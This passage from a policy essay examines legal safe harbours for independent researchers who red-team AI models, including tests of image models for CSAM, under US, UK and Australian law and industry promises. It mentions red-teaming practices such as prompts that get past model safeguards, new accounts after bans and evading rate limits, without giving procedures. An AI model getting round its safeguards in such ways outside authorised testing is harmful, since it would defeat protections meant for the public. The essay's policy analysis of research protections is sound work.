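Australia's federal Criminal Code is closer to the British approach. It has a defence for conduct that benefits the public. This can include scientific, medical or educational research, but only if a minister has approved the research in writing. The defence long predates image models, and a company's routine safety test might not count as research. State offences could cause further difficulty. Still, an Australian university could in principle ask for approval today, while British researchers don't yet have a scheme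 to apply to.

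## What happens to independent researchers who are left out?

In the United States, no minister can give a university permission to test AI models for CSAM. If Congress protected only a developer's employees and contractors, as Pfefferkorn suggested, a university researcher would need the developer's agreement, and the developer could refuse. In 2024 a large group of researchers had asked AI companies to protect any outsider who tests a model in good faith, whether or not the company likes them.

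### The 2024 proposal

Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors made the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They were worried mainly about unauthorised access, where a researcher could lose an account that the rest of their work depended on. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes image models, had done so most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had helped show that Midjourney's model had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the account used for that work without warning or explanation.

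Much of the evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this left out people whom the legal risk had deterred altogether. They also thought uncertainty might push researchers towards milder work, such as testing text instead of images.

Under the proposal, each company would make two promises. The legal promise was not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research within the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, and waive any terms of use that forbade the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

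Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it did, and restore any account it had suspended for honest research. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests, which is probably the hardest part for a company to accept.

In return, researchers could test only the systems the company had opened to testing, and would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

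Meta and Anthropic already protected security researchers but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered ending that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because researchers can't rely on a promise that the company may interpret as it likes. If the company did sue, the researcher would have to justify the work in court. Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent reviewer for account suspensions.

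The proposal addresses the worry about misuse by making protection depend on researchers' conduct, which somebody would check afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would have no protection, so the proposal argues that offenders would gain nothing. For accounts, it adds a check beforehand. Researchers could register a project, giving their names, affiliations, timetable and the topics that would break the usage policy. If the company's systems then flagged the account, staff could compare its activity with the plan. They could suspend any account with no plan on file.

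Registration works well against people who invent a research project after a company catches them. But the company would also check whether the account belonged to a recognised academic or research institution, which is a status test. An artist like Southen might have failed it. The authors admitted that objections to their proposal needed a fuller reply, and that the trade-off between wider research and misuse needed empirical study.

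### What developers have adopted since

The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) to the US Copyright Office cited the large number of signatures on the researchers' open letter as evidence of a chilling effect. The signatures show that many people were worried, but not how many studies they abandoned.

OpenAI and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, acted early. OpenAI responded to a draft of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to a summary by the paper's authors, who found the scope unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if users reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

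Since then, developers have been more willing to give access to researchers they choose than to give up control over who gets it. Anthropic gave one outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers, whom it selects through an application process and commissions for as little as five to ten hours a year in some cases, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Using outside testers is better than testing everything in-house, but it doesn't help critics whom OpenAI doesn't select.

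HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, has come closest to what the researchers wanted. On 20 January 2026, it announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its AI systems, exempts researchers from some of its terms of service, and supports them if a third party sues. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers, adds that a company shouldn't decide on its own whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

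Companies choose whether to adopt the AI statement, and it covers only systems they own or control. It doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, so an image model that isn't on the list stays off limits. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but a customer hasn't necessarily adopted the statement. If a company and a researcher can't agree about good faith, the guide refers them to best practices, which may not resolve much in a new field.

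HackerOne says its statement is in line with later work on how outsiders should report flaws, including the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Reporting needs special care when the flaw involves CSAM. Security researchers can usually attach a working example to a report, but attaching an illegal image would be distributing it.

### Copyright and anti-hacking law

Researchers want these promises partly because the law on unauthorised access protects them unevenly. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another, to cover research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too, and the Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child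 abuse material as one example.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights called the research socially important but concluded that the obstacle was terms of service and the companies that enforced them, not section 1201. An exemption from section 1201 can't change a contract. Some opponents had made the same argument, and two of them also worried that the exemption could cover Blu-ray players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them.

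The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Warner had both written to the Copyright Office to stress the value of this research. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency disagreed with the Office, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register of Copyrights suggested that Congress might want to act.

The Office's reasoning was more useful to researchers than its decision. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Office clarified that three common practices don't by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts that get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. A company can still close a researcher's account, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may still apply. The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright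 Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the new requests into ten classes and sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy reduces the risk of charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but only for security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing a model for racist answers, for example, might not count as security research.

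*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in ten state measures on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Four of the measures had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The review was by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers. It was about people who use AI models to test other computer systems, so it bears only indirectly on tests of the models themselves.

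According to the review, rules in this field also tend to favour institutions. New York's law exempts accredited colleges from developers' duties when they do academic AI research, but it gives no equivalent exemption to independent researchers, such as someone who finds bugs at home and has no institutional affiliation.

### Why a company's promise can't excuse a crime

An owner's consent removes most of the risk of unauthorised access. Connecticut's AI law similarly limits its definition of a cyberattack to access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner granted.

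AI developers cannot waive the CSAM statutes, because those laws exist to protect children and the public, not developers. Longpre and colleagues accepted this, writing that company promises would cover civil but not criminal liability, and that guaranteed protection for tests that produce illegal content might need a statute.

A company's safe harbour might not protect a researcher who tests its model for CSAM, even from the company itself. The 2024 proposal covers only research that abides by the law, so a researcher who generated an illegal image would lose the company's promise not to sue or ban them. The company would also have to report the image to NCMEC, which could lead the police to the researcher.

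Many researchers prefer models they can download, such as Meta's Llama, because they can test them without an account that a company could suspend. That works for a study of bias, but it doesn't remove the legal risk of testing an image model, which can still produce an illegal image when it runs on the researcher's own computer.

### The developer picks its own examiners

Only the state can protect CSAM testing, so a researcher whom the law leaves out has no legal way to do it. This is the main objection to protecting only a developer's staff and contractors, because the developer would then choose its own testers and could refuse anyone likely to embarrass it.

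A developer can exclude researchers without openly refusing them. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes, while those without connections might never hear back. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate flaws. A company could also hire a critic and then use the contract to keep the results private.

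xAI shows why this matters. It is hard to imagine the company giving a testing contract to the groups that complained about its image tool to the Federal Trade Commission in August 2025. Some researchers were already wary of Musk's companies. The 2024 paper cites a news report from the previous year in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared he might sue them.

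The problem would be worst when an outsider's evidence conflicts with a company's private results. Suppose an academic tests an image model with a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did with glasses, and concludes that the model's safeguards are weak. The company says it ran the direct test and found no problem. She can't check this, and neither can anyone else the company hasn't hired. A rule meant to keep offenders out would therefore also make the company's claim very hard to challenge.

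### Does illegal imagery justify stricter limits?

Supporters of the limit can reply that CSAM is too different from bias or security flaws for the same rule to suit all three. If a company wrongly accepts someone as a bias researcher, that person gets some offensive answers, but if the law wrongly accepts an offender as a CSAM tester, the offender gets illegal images, possibly of a recognisable child, and protection from prosecution. Bias research also benefits from many people with different backgrounds, who notice different things, while a CSAM test needs only a few trained people and a secure room.

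Outsiders can also do a lot without immunity. They have tested Grok's "spicy" mode, counted the images Grok had posted, and studied training-data filters without trying to generate CSAM.

These are good reasons for strict limits, but they don't explain why the developer should apply them. A public body or an independent laboratory could check testers' identities, records and equipment just as carefully, and it would have no product to defend. The developer would still have to take part in some tests, because it controls access before launch and can usually fix the model. A law could require outside testers to report to the developer first without letting the developer choose them.

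### Middle routes

Several arrangements fall between a promise open to everyone and a rule limited to the developer's own people.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the researcher | What the researcher gets | Protection if a test creates CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company red-team network | The developer | Access for commissioned tests | Only if a law covers contractors |
| Trusted intermediary | A university, public body or nonprofit | Access to the developer's model | Only if a law covers approved researchers |
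| Independent laboratory | The laboratory, under rules set by law | Results, but no images | Only if a law covers the laboratory and the person who designs the test |
| "Qualified researcher" in the SAFE KIDS Act | The Federal Trade Commission | Audit data and methods | None |

Longpre and colleagues favoured having companies let trusted intermediaries (universities, public bodies or nonprofits) decide who gets access, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares AI resources with researchers. Each intermediary would approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played this role for researchers who studied Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues recognised that companies might accept very few intermediaries or exclude the more critical ones, so for CSAM a public body should probably choose them.

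An intermediary could also run the tests itself. An academic would send a plan to a laboratory that the law allowed to generate the images, and would get back failure rates but no images, so an offender would have little reason to apply. The academic with the glasses study could use this process to find out whether the company's claim was right. The laboratory could also test downloadable models whose developers had disappeared, which isn't possible under a rule that relies on the developer's signature.

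This would be slower than testing directly, and failure rates can omit details that a specialist would notice in the images. The law would also have to protect the academic, because planning an illegal test together could otherwise count as conspiracy. The UK could develop something similar if ministers authorise a charity such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

A U.S. Senate bill would create an official status for outside researchers, but for a different purpose. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, which Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced in 2026, deals with AI chatbots and children. A "qualified researcher" must be affiliated with an academic institution, a nonprofit research organisation or an independent research entity, or otherwise show professional expertise in chatbots. Researchers must also satisfy the Federal Trade Commission that their purpose is legitimate, in the public interest and directly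 related to child safety, and commit to rules on ethics, confidentiality and security. A freelancer could therefore qualify without any developer's consent.

The status gives researchers much less than its name suggests. The bill would require chatbot providers to have yearly child-safety audits, and the Commission could let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated data from the audits. The Commission would also have to provide audit methods, overall statistics and anonymised case studies on request. Researchers who used the audit data would have to agree not to identify the companies in it, so they could show that some chatbots fail but not which ones. The bill would not give them access to the models or immunity from lawsuits, account bans or criminal charges.

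The auditors would have no immunity either, although they might need it more. They would have to test chatbots' actual outputs and follow the Commission's standards for adversarial testing on child safety. The bill forbids providers from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that depicts CSAM, but an auditor who tested for this directly could commit a crime. Complying with the bill would not be a defence to a criminal charge.

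Another provision would require providers to give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents in good faith, but also to hand over those reports to law enforcement on request. If a researcher reported that a chatbot had produced an illegal image during a test, that report might be used as evidence against them.

Still, a safe harbour law could borrow from the bill. It would bar auditors who had taken money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly examiner. (The drafting needs work, because providers would have to pay for their audits while auditors couldn't accept their money. The Commission could perhaps collect the fees and pay the auditors itself.)

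The bill would also protect employees and contractors from retaliation if they lawfully report child-safety incidents to the Commission or Congress, and no contract could waive that protection. If Congress limits immunity to a developer's staff and contractors, it should include a similar clause so that a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to silence the only people who may lawfully run the test.
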